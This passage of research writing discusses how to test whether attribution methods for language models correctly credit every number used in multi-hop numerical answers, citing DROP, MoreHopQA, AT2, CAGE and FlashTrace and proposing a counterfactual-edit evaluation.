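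When attribution scores are high for numbers outside the gold evidence, a comparison with that evidence would count those scores as mistakes. But the scores could be faithful, because a model may have to consider several numbers before rejecting the wrong ones. They could also be noise. Changing one of these numbers and checking whether the answer changes would help distinguish the two explanations, although the answer might stay the same if the model considers the number but rejects it whatever its value. On a subtraction question, the model might need one of these numbers to calculate the answer.

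More recent work often uses models that write out their reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues included DROP among the datasets they used to test how well their attention-based method, AT2, attributes a response to the reasoning before it. If the reasoning contains a line such as "12 − 7 = 5", a method can attribute the computed answer to that line, but this doesn't show whether the 12 and the 7 came from the right passages.

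CAGE and FlashTrace can trace credit back to the passages, but their tests on MoreHopQA used only deletion curves. No published test appears to check whether attribution scores identify every number used to compute an answer when those numbers come from separate passages.

Such a test would be fairly easy to build because MoreHopQA already labels both supporting passages, and the datasets it draws on could supply distractors. For the numerical questions, researchers could change each underlying fact so that the correct answer becomes a specific new number. They could then compute attribution scores separately for the questions where the model's answer followed both edits and for those where it didn't.
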